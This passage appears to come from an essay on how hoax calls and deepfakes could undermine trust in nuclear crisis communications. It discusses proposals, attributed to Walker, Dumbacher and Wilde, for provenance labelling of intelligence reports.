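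Suppose a missile test goes wrong and the country responsible calls its rival to explain. This true reassurance could prevent a war, but an attacker would say the same thing to gain time. Walker notes that a hoax call creates distrust even when somebody detects it. A leader whom a hoaxer has recently embarrassed may keep the real counterpart waiting or refuse the call, and the delay could matter more than anything the hoaxer said.

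Widespread deepfakes give crews who compare codes little reason to doubt a properly authenticated message. But if a fake video of an attack is circulating and the president calls to order retaliation, senior officers may wonder whether the president has believed the video. They can explain what the sensors show and urge the president to wait, but if their suspicion is wrong, they could delay the response to a real attack.

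General warnings to be suspicious can't solve this problem, because they make people doubt true messages as well as false ones. Showing officials where information came from helps more. Dumbacher points to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government and marks reports that contain machine-generated content. She wants other intelligence agencies to adopt common labels and participants in critical national security calls to use only verified, unaltered data. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, similarly relies more on institutions than on software to protect against deepfakes. A label that traced a report to a particular satellite or to an anonymous account would give a president a reason to believe the report or set it aside. With a label that read only "possibly fake", the president would have the same doubt and less time.
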